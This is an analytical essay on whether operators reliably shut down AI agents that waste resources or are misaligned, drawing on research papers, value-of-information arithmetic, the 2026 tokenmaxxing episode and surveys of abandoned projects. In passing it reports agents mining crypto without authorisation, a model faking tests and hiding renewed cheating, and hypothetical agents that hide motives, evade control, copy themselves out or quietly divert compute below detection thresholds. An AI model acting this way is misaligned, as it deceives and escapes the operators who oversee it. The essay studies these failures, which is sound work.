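# Would operators shut down AI systems that underperform or waste resources?

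## The argument and its premises

AI systems sometimes pursue aims that their operators, or society, did not intend. Researchers call this misalignment, and some of them expect that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could do catastrophic damage. A common economic reply is that a system that works badly or wastes computing power costs its operators money, so they will shut it down and install something better. On this view, the bad systems disappear over time, and the problem shrinks without much help from safety researchers or governments.

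Suppose a chemical company wants to know which of three solvents is safest for a new coating. It gives the question to a research agent, a program that uses a language model to search for documents, read them and write an answer. The company allows the agent 100 searches. After 40, the agent has the evidence it needs. It uses the other 60 to catalogue the solvents' manufacturers, with founding dates and former names, then delivers a correct answer and a long appendix that the company didn't ask for.

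The company is fictional, but the set-up is familiar in research. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) defines it formally. The agent receives a question and a budget of B searches, and at every step its state consists of the material it has gathered and the budget it has left. When the budget reaches zero, the agent can still reason but can't search. The budget counts searches because a search costs orders of magnitude more than having the model produce the equivalent tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill AI use) itself.

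Agents also search more than they need to. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, trained a search agent with a reward that depended only on the final answer. By step 50 of training, the agent almost never answered from its own knowledge, even when that knowledge was enough. Later in training, about half of its searches came after it already had sufficient evidence. Agents can also search too little. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), a standard agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.77 searches with a budget of 30 and 14.24 with a budget of 100, and its accuracy hardly changed.

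### Operators, and what they can stop

The chemical company is the operator, the organisation that runs the system and can decide to stop it. The chemist who types the question is a user. The laboratory that trained the underlying model is its developer, and it may never learn that the catalogue exists. A regulator can forbid a use or order a withdrawal, but it does not run the system. These roles sometimes coincide, as when a laboratory runs its own chatbot. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and note that in principle a different entity could do each. The separation matters for shutdown because each party can stop different things.

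"Switching it off" is ambiguous in the same way. The company can stop one run by killing the job when the catalogue begins, but the same agent can still compile the same catalogue tomorrow. It can cancel the contract and take its questions elsewhere, but the agent will go on compiling catalogues for other customers. Retiring the model everywhere is normally the developer's decision, and even the developer loses that option once it has published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can then download to run a copy. Someone who argues that misaligned AI will disappear needs to show that it would be retired everywhere, and everyday experience of cancelled jobs and contracts is evidence only that companies stop runs and end deployments.

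The more common response to a fault is to keep the system and train it further. Tang and colleagues sort earlier remedies for over-searching into two classes. The first is better prompting and routing, and the second is further reinforcement learning (training by reward). Neither includes shutdown. This is weak evidence about what companies do, since people who study training will naturally propose more of it. But the response was similar in a more alarming case. When ROME, an agent that an Alibaba-affiliated team was building, tried to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation, the team tightened the agent's restrictions, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

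Retraining takes some skill. When Tang and colleagues penalised the agent by a fixed amount for each search, it stopped making searches it needed, its accuracy fell below that of the unpenalised agent, and training collapsed at around step 250. Their better method compares the agent's attempts at a question with and without search. If the agent reliably succeeds without searching, every search lowers its reward. If it needs to search, only searches beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt lower its reward. The penalties begin only once the agent has learned to search well and apply only to fully correct answers. On a small open model, averaged over seven question-answering benchmarks, this method gave 48.7% accuracy with 0.97 searches per question. The most accurate rival method reached 49.8% but used 2.19 searches.

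The over-searching agent therefore stays in use, cheaper and nearly as accurate as its best rival. This kind of repair removes the measured fault, but other effects of the earlier training may well remain when the model returns to service with a better record.

### Bad work, waste and wrong aims

Underperformance means doing the assigned task worse than the operator expects, or worse than an available alternative would. Waste means using resources on something worth less to the operator than those resources. The catalogue is waste if it is worth less to the company than 60 searches, but the lack of a request for it does not by itself make it waste. Some research that looks idle is worth the resources it uses. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that investigates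 minor anomalies because experience has shown the habit to be useful in the long run.

Misalignment concerns an AI's aims. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition covers motives, not knowledge or ability, so an assistant who buys someone apples, wrongly believing that they prefer apples to oranges, is still aligned. Christiano admits that the definition is extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear how words like "motive" and "intention" apply to a machine.

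*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) makes a similar distinction about resources. In its model, a firm's AI agent splits its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the underlying problem. Capacity used for the unauthorised task counts as diversion, but capacity used in a failed debugging attempt does not, because the agent was working on its assigned job.

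The solvent catalogue fits more than one of these descriptions. The agent may just be a poor judge of when it has read enough, or its training may have left it with a drive to collect facts, which happened to look like diligence on every earlier job. The bill is the same either way, so the company cannot tell from it which agent it has. The difference might appear only later, for example when the agent gets a much larger budget and less supervision.

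A system can also have harmful aims without wasting anything. Korinek and Balwit give the example of Mark, who develops a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. The model succeeds but also sharply increases political polarisation, and Mark does not change course when he finds out. Korinek and Balwit call this a failure of social alignment, the fit with the goals of everyone the system affects. Direct alignment, the fit with the operator's own goals, is perfect, so nobody at Mark's company has a reason to complain about performance.

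### The four premises

Set out in full, the economic reply needs four premises:

1. The operator can tell that a system underperforms, wastes resources or misbehaves.
2. The operator bears the cost, and so prefers to stop it.
3. The operator can stop it.
4. What replaces it is better in the respect that matters.

If these premises hold generally, wasteful and misaligned systems do not last. They hold very well for the solvent agent. The search log lists 60 queries about company histories, the company using the agent pays for each query and can cancel at any time, and it could easily recognise a rival product that stops after 40 searches as an improvement.

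The argument can easily fail if the operator doesn't notice the waste. Suppose the agent reports that all 100 searches were necessary and nobody opens the log. The company sees an expensive but thorough agent and has no reason to act. In the ROME case, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* (2026), a firewall at Alibaba Cloud raised the alarm after it detected traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. An operator who judged the agent by its answers alone would have had much less evidence of a problem.

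Or suppose the catalogue includes personal details of the manufacturers' employees. The harm falls on those employees, and the company may still be satisfied with the appendix. Economists call a harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. The central externality in Pinter's model is that diversion raises the probability of a loss to the whole economy, while each investor treats that probability as given.

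Operators can also gradually lose the power to stop a system. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) tells a hypothetical story in which AI agents convince their overseers that an easily accessible off-switch is a needless liability, and the savvier agents work their way into power grids and financial systems. This is speculation about future systems, and the solvent agent will not persuade anyone to keep a subscription they want to cancel.

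The premise about replacement is easy to overlook. Suppose the company switches to a rival agent because it finishes in 40 searches, but the rival saves some of that effort by occasionally inventing a reference. The new agent uses fewer searches, which is what the company measured, but its references are less reliable for whoever has to work with the coating.

### Useless, harmful, safe

Discussions of the reply tend to conflate three claims: that operators stop useless systems, that they stop harmful systems, and that the remaining systems are safe. The first claim is the most plausible, but it does not imply the third, as some arithmetic shows. Someone who accepts the first can easily assume that the third follows.

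Suppose the company tries out 100 agents and drops the 30 that are plainly useless. Ten of the original 100 have a harmful habit that doesn't show up in their reports, such as copying confidential files to an outside server. If the habit is unrelated to uselessness, the company drops about three of the ten along with the other useless agents, and about seven remain among the 70 survivors. The company has removed every useless agent, but the share of harmful agents is still about 10%.

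The result changes if harmfulness is correlated with usefulness. If the harmful agents are clumsy, so that the company drops six of the ten, their share of the remaining agents falls to 4 in 70, a little under 6%. If they are unusually capable and the company drops only one, their share rises to 9 in 70, or nearly 13%. Much of the disagreement about the economic reply is over which of these cases is typical.

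Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's ordinary usefulness is very weak evidence of what drives it. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another part of the supplement, they compare an AI that "deeply wants to be helpful" with one whose stranger drives merely line up with helpfulness under typical conditions. Both act helpfully in those conditions, so an observer can tell them apart only in edge cases. One of their edge cases is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which in early 2025 would sometimes cheat on hard programming tasks by faking the tests. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. Anthropic had detected the fault, at least in part, in its own evaluations and described it in the model's documentation, but released the model anyway.

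That example shows that a system can be commercially useful without behaving as its operator intends, whereas the reply depends on the two being nearly the same. The example does not show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had hidden aims, since a model that fakes tests may have learned only that passing tests earns reward.

### Who makes the argument, and what hangs on it

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, comes close to the reply in its strong form. In a 2015 book he wrote that a learned system that did not do what people want "would be severely unfit and soon die out". The philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote this passage in *The Selfish Machine* but make a more careful case. They reject the idea that competition will breed selfish AI by default. Human designers, they argue, decide which AI systems to launch, modify or abandon, much as breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and will presumably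 try to remove systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit. But they warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could select for lethal systems on purpose. They also grant that an agent that was already selfish and understood how humans were selecting could be expected to hide its motives.

Hendrycks, whom they are answering, expects competition to push the other way. An agent that works under the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks it, so he argues that companies that adopt the less scrupulous agent will tend to win. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a formal model in which either outcome is possible. If people preferentially restore helpful AI systems after failures, selection can favour helpfulness. When their evaluation is imperfect, however, strong penalties can favour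 systems that only appear to comply, or that evade control. Even when selection favours alignment, the resulting alignment is sometimes not enough for human survival in the model.

The future that Hendrycks fears requires misaligned systems to stay in service, take over more and more decisions and shape their successors. If the reply held and operators reliably dropped such systems early, few would get that far, so catastrophic risk would be lower and the case for strict regulation would be weaker.

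Even if all four premises are true, shutdown may come too late. The reply relies on trial and error, which works only when the operator can recover from the errors. The chemical company loses 60 searches and learns to buy a different agent. But if a system's first serious misstep is irreversible, its operator may notice the problem, want to stop the system, succeed in stopping it and choose a better successor, all after the damage is done.

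## When gathering information is a waste

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better someone expects to do by learning a fact before choosing than by choosing without it. It is a standard way to measure what the solvent agent's 60 extra searches were worth to the company.

Suppose a gamble pays 100 or 0 with equal chance, and a safe option pays 60. The gamble is worth 50 on average, so someone who knows nothing more should take the safe option. A seller then offers to reveal the gamble's outcome in advance. Half the time the outcome is 100 and the buyer takes the gamble, and the other half it is 0 and the buyer takes the safe 60. The average is 80, so the information is worth 20. Buying it for 5 is sensible because that leaves 75 on average, but buying it for 30 leaves only 50, which is less than the 60 from taking the safe option without it.

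In general, if *u(a, s)* is the payoff of action *a* when the facts are *s*, the value of learning *s* is

E[max over *a* of *u(a, s)*] − max over *a* of E[*u(a, s)*],

where E stands for the average over everything that *s* might be. The left-hand term is the result of choosing after learning (80), and the right-hand term is the result of choosing before (60).

A tip from a less reliable seller is worth less. If the tip is right 80% of the time, the gamble is worth 80 after a favorable tip, and the tip is worth 10. If the tip is right only 60% of the time, it is worth nothing. The buyer still learns something about the gamble, but even after a favorable tip the gamble is worth only 60, so the buyer has no reason to change their decision.

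Howard (1966), an engineer at Stanford, developed a way to value information by imagining a clairvoyant who removes uncertainty for a fee. No real investigation of the same question is worth more than the highest fee worth paying the clairvoyant. In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own cost, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. Its expected profit is 27/96. Knowing its own cost would add 1/96, and knowing the rival bid would add 27/96. If the unit is a million dollars, the company should pay at most about $10,400 for the first fact and $281,000 for the second. Knowing the rival bid is worth much more because it lets the company control whether it wins.

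Howard also found that both facts together are worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. An operator who judges each of an agent's searches separately can therefore undervalue them as a group.

An agent can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) includes two transcripts in which a model chooses among 14 options and pays to inspect each one. Before training, the model found the best option early but inspected all the others anyway, paid 134 in total and finished with −40.71. After training, it stopped at eight inspections, paid 27, chose the same option and finished with 66.29. The six extra inspections cost 107, and the best option so far was worth 93.29, so they would have been worthwhile only if they had revealed an option worth more than 200.

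*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) tries to improve such choices by giving the agent a probability for each possible state of the world, estimated from earlier data. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the same calculation to an agent deciding whether to interrupt its user with a question.

### Curiosity as an aim and as a means

Two hypothetical research agents face the gamble. The collector wants knowledge for its own sake, while the planner seeks only knowledge that helps it get other things it wants. The fact is worth 20 to the planner and 35 to the collector, which would give up an extra 15 just for the satisfaction of knowing the outcome. At a price of 5, both buy it, and the operator cannot tell them apart. At a price of 30, only the collector buys it, and its operator ends up with 50 instead of 60.

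Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement that a capable mind can learn without curiosity, although people often assume otherwise. The hardest case for their view is an odd patch of dirt that nobody has any particular reason to investigate. A curious person might dig there and find treasure, even though no obvious calculation would have recommended digging. They reply that an AI could adopt a policy of always checking strange noises, and checking discoloured ground when that takes little effort, then refine the policy as results came in. It would find the treasure about as often as the curious person, without being distracted by "useless puzzle games".

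Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a planner would have no reason to turn itself into a collector. People open car doors because they want to go somewhere, and a drug that made opening car doors enjoyable would not make them better drivers. They don't claim that every AI will be a planner, but they think a superintelligence most likely would be, partly because an AI that began with a drive for curiosity might replace it with something more efficient.

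*A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, a forum post, makes a similar argument. It distinguishes curiosity as something people enjoy and value, as an evolved drive, and as a set of useful behaviours, and argues that an effective AI probably needs the behaviours but won't necessarily value them. One commenter objects that although a superintelligence could arrive at curious behaviour through planning, it must first become that capable, and a curiosity drive is a very effective way to help a system learn during training. Another replies, in effect, that AI systems can do without much of that drive because copies can pool their experience and learn from enormous records of human behaviour.

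The objection seems right about how drives could arise. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves compare trained AI systems to squirrels, which hoard nuts because they want to and not because they understand winter. Training likewise tends to keep whatever shallow drive produces good results. So a search agent could well come out of training with a drive to collect facts for their own sake, and a company could well deploy it, but that doesn't settle whether it would last.

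A maximally curious AI would be a poor employee. In 2023 Elon Musk proposed that his company xAI build one, on the theory that it would find humanity interesting and so preserve it. The main objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) is that the plan is unsafe, since scientists who are curious about fruit flies usually harm them. The post also questions whether such a system "helps do office work", since it might find insects more interesting than the problem someone has given it. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) argues more formally that any realistic environment contains practically unlimited information, so an agent that gathers it indiscriminately may spend its lifetime on things that don't matter.

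The case against an AI that gathers information is weaker where knowledge is the product. A university, for example, might be glad to have one. But somebody still has to choose which questions to fund, and the AI may pursue questions the funder wouldn't choose.

### What selection against waste removes

Suppose an operator keeps whichever agent gives the best answers for the money. Not every operator does this, and some companies have rewarded staff for heavy AI use regardless of what it produced. An operator who does will keep the planner over the collector, because the collector does worse each time it spends more on a fact than the fact is worth to the job.

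That comparison does not depend on the planner's aims, because the formula for the value of information works with any payoff function. An agent that wants to write good reports has reason not to spend 30 on a fact worth 20, and so does an agent that wants to copy itself to an outside server. Selection against useless inquiry therefore favours systems that find things out efficiently, but we can infer very little from it about what they want to do with the results.

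However, a planner with aims of its own will sometimes need facts that the operator doesn't. An agent that wants to copy itself may look up the addresses and passwords of other machines, and those searches are useful to the agent but a waste to the operator. Selection therefore acts against misaligned planners in proportion to the resources their private searches use, and has little effect on those whose searches use few.

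Many current agents keep searching a source after judging its results useless. A collector would lose interest in the source, and a planner would stop spending resources on it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool that they had secretly broken so that it returned irrelevant paragraphs. Every model whose judgments they recorded called the results useless 97–100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one, although it got 114 right when the researchers forced it to answer.

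Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, would not call this behaviour curiosity either. They use the word only for systems that maintain a model of how their environment responds, improve it as they go, choose actions to learn from them, and retain what they learn. They argue that current language-model agents mostly sample different actions from a fixed model.

Zhang and colleagues addressed the problem by adding a rule to the surrounding software that let the agent do nothing but answer once it had judged five results in a row useless. Success with the broken tool rose for every model. Putting the same rule in the instructions worked only partly. Like retraining, the software rule leaves the model in service. One newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, partly stopped in response to the evidence without being prompted, which suggests that such waste may shrink as models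 improve.

### Basic research

The concept is hard to apply mainly when nobody can predict an inquiry's payoff. Howard thought his method applied to founding a research laboratory as much as to testing light bulbs, and in principle it does. Suppose each research project costs 1 and has a one-in-a-hundred chance of returning 300. A hundred projects cost 100 and return 300 on average, so the programme is a good investment even though about 99 of them produce nothing.

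An operator who judges by results could easily shut down this excellent programme. The chance that its first 50 projects all fail is about 60%, so a rule that shuts a system down after 50 straight failures would end the programme more often than not.

Information is also worth more if it can be reused. In the gamble, the fact was worth 20 because it settled one choice. If it would settle ten such choices, it is worth 200, and paying 30 for it makes sense. The solvent agent's catalogue might not be a waste if the company expected to ask ten more questions about the same manufacturers. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent that abandons a source at the first useless result also loses any useful results the source would have given later.

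An operator cannot reliably identify a collector by counting failures, because a planner doing basic research also fails most of the time. The two differ in how they choose their projects, and an operator has to look at the reasons for those choices to tell them apart.

### A system that only raises its own score

Researchers have long known that curiosity can lead an agent to do no work at all. One way to encourage exploration is to reward an agent whenever it fails to predict what it sees next. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes an environment with a television that shows a new random image each time the agent presses a button. The images give the agent no useful information, but it can never learn to predict them, so it keeps getting rewarded. It gets the highest score by watching television forever. Amayuelas and colleagues recount that later designs reward the rate at which predictions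 improve, so the agent gets no reward for watching random noise.

The economic reply works very well for the television-watcher, because it produces nothing, its operator can see that, and nobody else has an interest in keeping it. The same is true of an AI that sets its own happiness to the maximum, a possibility Yudkowsky and Soares mention in passing.

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a milder example, an AI that largely wants to help but whose drive to score well makes its safety work sloppy. The post calls this somewhat similar to the current situation. The operator would probably keep such an AI because it does plenty of useful work, and might try the post's proposal of satisfying the drive with few resources so that it stops interfering.

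### A system that diverts 2%

Suppose, finally, that an agent does its job well but diverts 2% of its budget to its own purposes. Suppose also that it doesn't hide this, and that the operator knows exactly how much an honest agent would use on average. If usage varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10%, the average of *n* runs has a standard error of 10%/√*n*. The usual rule of thumb is to take an excess seriously when it reaches two standard errors. For a 2% excess, the standard error must be 1%, which takes 100 runs.

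Even after 100 runs, the operator would miss the excess about half the time, because chance is as likely to push the measured value below the threshold as above it. The operator would need about 200 runs to catch it four times out of five.

Real agents' costs vary more than this. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the Kimi K3 model 2,700 times on five coding tasks and found that the cost of repeats of the same task typically varied by a factor of 1.34 (again, one standard deviation). With that much variation, the two-standard-error rule requires (2 × ln 1.34 / ln 1.02)², or nearly 900 runs.

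A company that runs an agent thousands of times a day could collect 900 runs in a morning, but it would still need a baseline. If the agent has diverted 2% since its first day, its normal usage already includes the diversion, and the operator has no unaffected copy to compare it with. Comparing it with another model doesn't help much, because models differ by far more than 2% for reasons unrelated to diversion. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks. They also found that the most expensive of four runs at the same problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and that the expensive runs often involved repeatedly viewing and editing the same files. An operator looking for savings would sensibly start with those expensive runs.

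The operator can also calculate the value of information for its own inquiries. Suppose it spends $1 million a year on the agent and thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is diverting 2% of that. A perfect audit would have a 10% chance of saving $20,000 a year, so it is worth at most $2,000 a year in savings. If the audit costs $10,000, an operator that cares only about its computing bill should not order one. But the bill would be the same whether the agent used the diverted computing to catalogue solvent manufacturers or to break into other companies' systems, so this calculation leaves out any harm the agent might do.

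## How operators have dealt with AI that costs more than it returns

Even a careful operator would find it hard to catch an agent that diverts 2% of its budget. Pointless work should be much easier to catch when all of it appears on the bill, but in 2026 several large companies paid for a great deal of it. They had ranked employees by how much AI they used, and some employees climbed the rankings by giving AI agents tasks nobody needed done. People in Silicon Valley called this "tokenmaxxing".

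### Tokenmaxxing

Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the e-commerce company Shopify probably built the first such ranking in 2025. Microsoft had one from January 2026. An employee at Meta built "Claudeonomics", named after Anthropic's Claude models, which used data from more than 85,000 employees and listed the 250 heaviest users. Salesforce gave its engineers a desktop tool showing the minimum they should spend on coding tools, at one point $100 a month on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor.

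Managers wanted to know which employees were good with AI, and tokens were easy to count. Some of the encouragement to use more tokens came from people who profit from it. ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens. But Meta's technology chief also praised heavy use, saying that his best engineer spent as much as his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result.

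A Microsoft engineer told Gergely how to inflate token counts: ask the AI questions that the documentation already answers, have it prototype a feature nobody intends to build, and use an agent for jobs that are quicker by hand. At Salesforce, developers looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed to spend slightly more than the average. Some Meta employees had agents do research for hours just to use up tokens. On 12 May, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Amazon employees were doing much the same. Amazon had told them that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching the counts anyway.

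Meta's employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. Gergely calculates that this would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, but guesses that Meta paid more than $100 million after discounts. The lower figure seems closer to the truth. ITPro's *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’* (2026) cites an index that put the price of a million tokens at just over $2 in June. At $2, Meta's tokens would have cost about $120 million, and the roughly 280 billion tokens used by the heaviest single user would have cost about $560,000.

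Companies acted quickly once the waste became public. Meta's ranking disappeared within two days of a report in The Information, a technology news site, according to *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026). In April, Uber's technology chief told the same site that the company had already used up its AI budget for the year. Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool, with a procedure for exceptions, according to *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget* (Lung, 2 June 2026). By mid-June, about a month after the Financial Times report, Amazon had closed its ranking, KiroRank. According to Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI*, the company described KiroRank as an informal project by employees.

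Other companies followed. The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’* listed new limits at AT&T and Walmart in June. Microsoft reportedly did not warn engineers against treating token use as productivity until August, seven months after its ranking appeared, according to Kumari's *Beyond tokenmaxxing* (2026). Apple has been lowering its daily AI spending limit per employee from $300 to $200, according to Business Standard's *Enterprises face a reckoning in their AI costs*.

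The waste lasted between about one and seven months, depending on the company and on when one starts counting. The companies had the evidence from the beginning. At Meta, colleagues could read one another's prompts, and engineers there told Gergely that anyone who did so could see that the top-ranked users were producing throwaway work. Gergely is surprised that Meta needed press coverage to reach the same conclusion. One long-serving engineer suspects that Meta didn't need it, and that the real aim was to collect records of AI use to train the company's next coding model. If that is right, some of the apparent waste was spending on training data, though the engineer offers no evidence beyond Meta's incentive.

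None of these companies is reported to have stopped using AI because of the waste. They removed rankings, set budgets and looked for cheaper ways to do the same work. *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) reports that Uber's weekly requests to AI agents grew 9.4 times between February and late August, while its total AI spending stayed flat from April. Uber sent smaller tasks to cheaper models, limited how much text a session could hold, and showed engineers the running cost. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Uber's technology chief, who credited efficiency and denied that restricting access played any part. That is hard to reconcile with the $1,500 limits, although employees who rarely reach a limit may not feel restricted by it.

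Amazon also kept using metrics after KiroRank. It began to track "normalized deployments", meaning AI-generated code that proves useful, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. In late October, *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reported on a revised guideline for Amazon's software engineers.

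### Whether the episode was overstated

Huang and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, think the press exaggerated the problem. They talked to more than 50 corporate customers and found that most had set budgets, from $250 per employee a month to tens of thousands, and that at many of them most employees stayed far below the limit. They blame the trouble at Meta and Uber on "poor incentives and lax oversight" that they did not find elsewhere. They also point out that the median customer of Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, spent only $136 per employee a year on AI, compared with almost $90,000 at the 99th percentile.

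SemiAnalysis is probably right about the typical company, which can't waste much on $136. But its sample isn't random, since it found many of its interviewees at an industry conference, and it has a business interest in the subject because it sells forecasts of AI companies' revenue. More importantly, its explanation does little to support the economic reply, which depends on operators having good incentives and paying attention. Meta and Uber are among the most technically capable operators in the world.

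Across the economy, growth in corporate spending on AI tokens slowed from 42% in July to 1.5% over August and September, then rose to 8.9% in the month to 23 October, according to Ramp figures reported in UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*. Ramp's chief economist attributes the slowdown partly to price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic and partly to companies' own controls. The number of tokens used kept growing throughout, so the correction mainly reduced the cost of using AI.

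### Abandoned projects

Statistics on abandoned AI projects appear to support the reply more directly. In June 2025, the research and advisory company Gartner predicted that businesses would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor risk controls (Gartner, 2025). In May 2026, it predicted that 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps found only after something went wrong in live use (Gartner, 2026).

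Both figures are forecasts, and Gartner's announcements do not explain how it arrived at them. They also measure different things, and the later one could come true with very few shutdowns. Suppose every enterprise runs 20 agents, and each agent independently has a one-in-forty chance of being demoted or removed. About 40% of enterprises (1 − 0.975²⁰) would then demote or remove at least one agent, as forecast, while 39 of every 40 agents carried on as before. Demoted agents would also still be running, perhaps with a human approving each action.

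The best-known survey figure comes from S&P Global, a financial information company. Its *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) reports that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before they reached production, up from 17% a year earlier. The average organisation had scrapped 46% of its trial projects. The failure rate had previously been falling, according to an earlier summary of the same survey (S&P Global, 2025).

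People often misquote this survey finding. *The AI graveyard* (Forristal), for example, misreports it as companies abandoning about 42% of AI initiatives. The survey also dates from October and November 2024, when AI systems were much weaker than today's, and it covers projects that companies dropped before production. An operator that cancels a trial is exercising the kind of judgment the reply describes, but at the point when cancelling is easiest, before customers or other software depend on the system. The figures are therefore very weak evidence of whether companies stop AI that is already at work. According to *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026), a later edition of the survey found many projects stuck in limited deployment, which means they had not succeeded but had not been cancelled either.

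The most useful survey on deployed agents is KPMG's. The consultancy asked 2,145 senior leaders in April and May 2026 whether they had questioned, delayed or scaled back AI agents because costs had begun to outweigh value. PPC Land (2026) gives the full breakdown:

| Response | Share of leaders |
|---|---|
| Scaled back or narrowed a deployment | 24% |
| Delayed or paused further rollout | 25% |
| Questioned the decision but changed nothing | 22% |
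| Saw costs and value remain aligned | 24% |
| Had not deployed agents | 5% |

The top two rows give the headline finding that nearly half of organisations cut back. The first three rows cover the 71% of leaders who had noticed a problem, and about three in ten of those did nothing about it. None of the answers was "shut the agents down". KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) describes the organisations that acted as having "rephased" their deployments, which seems accurate.

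Companies that sell related software have reported more dramatic numbers. Cloudera, which sells data and AI platforms, reported in October that 89% of organisations had scaled back or redesigned AI plans because of token costs, according to ITPro, though a redesign could mean spending the same money on a different model. SnapLogic, which sells tools for connecting business data, reported that 54% of enterprises had abandoned agentic projects because of unclear value, and blamed their poor data foundations, according to TechRadar's *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'*. Orgvue, which sells software for planning organisations, reported in *92% of organizations have invested in AI* (2026) that 35% had seen AI projects fail and another 43% had projects stuck in trials. Each of these companies benefits if customers believe that AI projects fail because they lack its product, so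 I would put little weight on the exact percentages. Two of these surveys also give reasons why companies persist, which I find more interesting.

About half of the IT decision-makers in SnapLogic's survey felt pressure to keep investing in agents, often from the top of the organisation. In Orgvue's survey, 57% of business leaders said they had deployed AI because their competitors had. A manager at a manufacturing company told S&P Global's researchers that their team was "constantly pushing the brakes" on AI goals, which mostly came from top executives, because the benefits didn't appear to exceed the cost of integration. In a survey Gartner (2026) published in September, only 22% of organisations had successfully spread AI across several business units, but 85% of business function leaders planned to spend more on it that year.

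### Products that closed

Companies sometimes end an AI product altogether. OpenAI closed its video-sharing app, Sora, in March 2026, about half a year after launching it. Forristal attributes the closure to high operating costs and trouble keeping users. Figgs AI, a role-play service that reportedly attracted more than a million users, shut down because its developers couldn't afford to keep it free. Relay, which automated office tasks, closed in August 2026 after OpenAI, Google and others built similar features into their own products.

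These cases illustrate the reply. The product cost more than it earned, and the company paying for it could see this and stopped. But closing a product often leaves the underlying technology running. OpenAI discontinued its Atlas browser after less than a year and moved the most useful features into ChatGPT. It did much the same with Operator, an agent that browsed the web for users. (OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o model from ChatGPT, despite protests from users attached to it, was a different sort of decision.) Microsoft's Recall, which took regular screenshots of a user's computer, caused a privacy outcry when Microsoft announced it in 2024. The company delayed it for nearly a year, redesigned it and released it.

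Of the closures on the list, Character.ai's has the most to do with harm. Its app let people talk to customised characters. Families sued, alleging that the chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides and self-harm. The company barred under-18s from open-ended chats in late 2025, agreed to settle several suits in early 2026, and filed for bankruptcy that October, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. The harm fell on users first, and it took years for the lawsuits to turn part of it into a cost to the company. The bankruptcy did not itself shut down the app, which kept running while the company looked for a buyer. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property.

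Forristal's list includes only products that closed, changed course or disappointed, so we can't tell from it what proportion of failing products survive. Research on older technology helps here, because researchers have counted systems that were still running when they should not have been.

### Idle servers, welfare debts and sepsis alarms

Companies leave many servers running that do no useful work, even though this kind of failure is easy to see. Koomey and Taylor (2015) examined about 4,000 physical servers in companies' data centres and found that 30% were "comatose", meaning they had delivered no useful information or computing services for at least six months while still drawing electricity. Their 2017 follow-up, which covered about 16,000 servers, found that roughly a quarter of the physical machines were comatose, along with about 30% of the virtual ones (simulated computers that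 share physical hardware).

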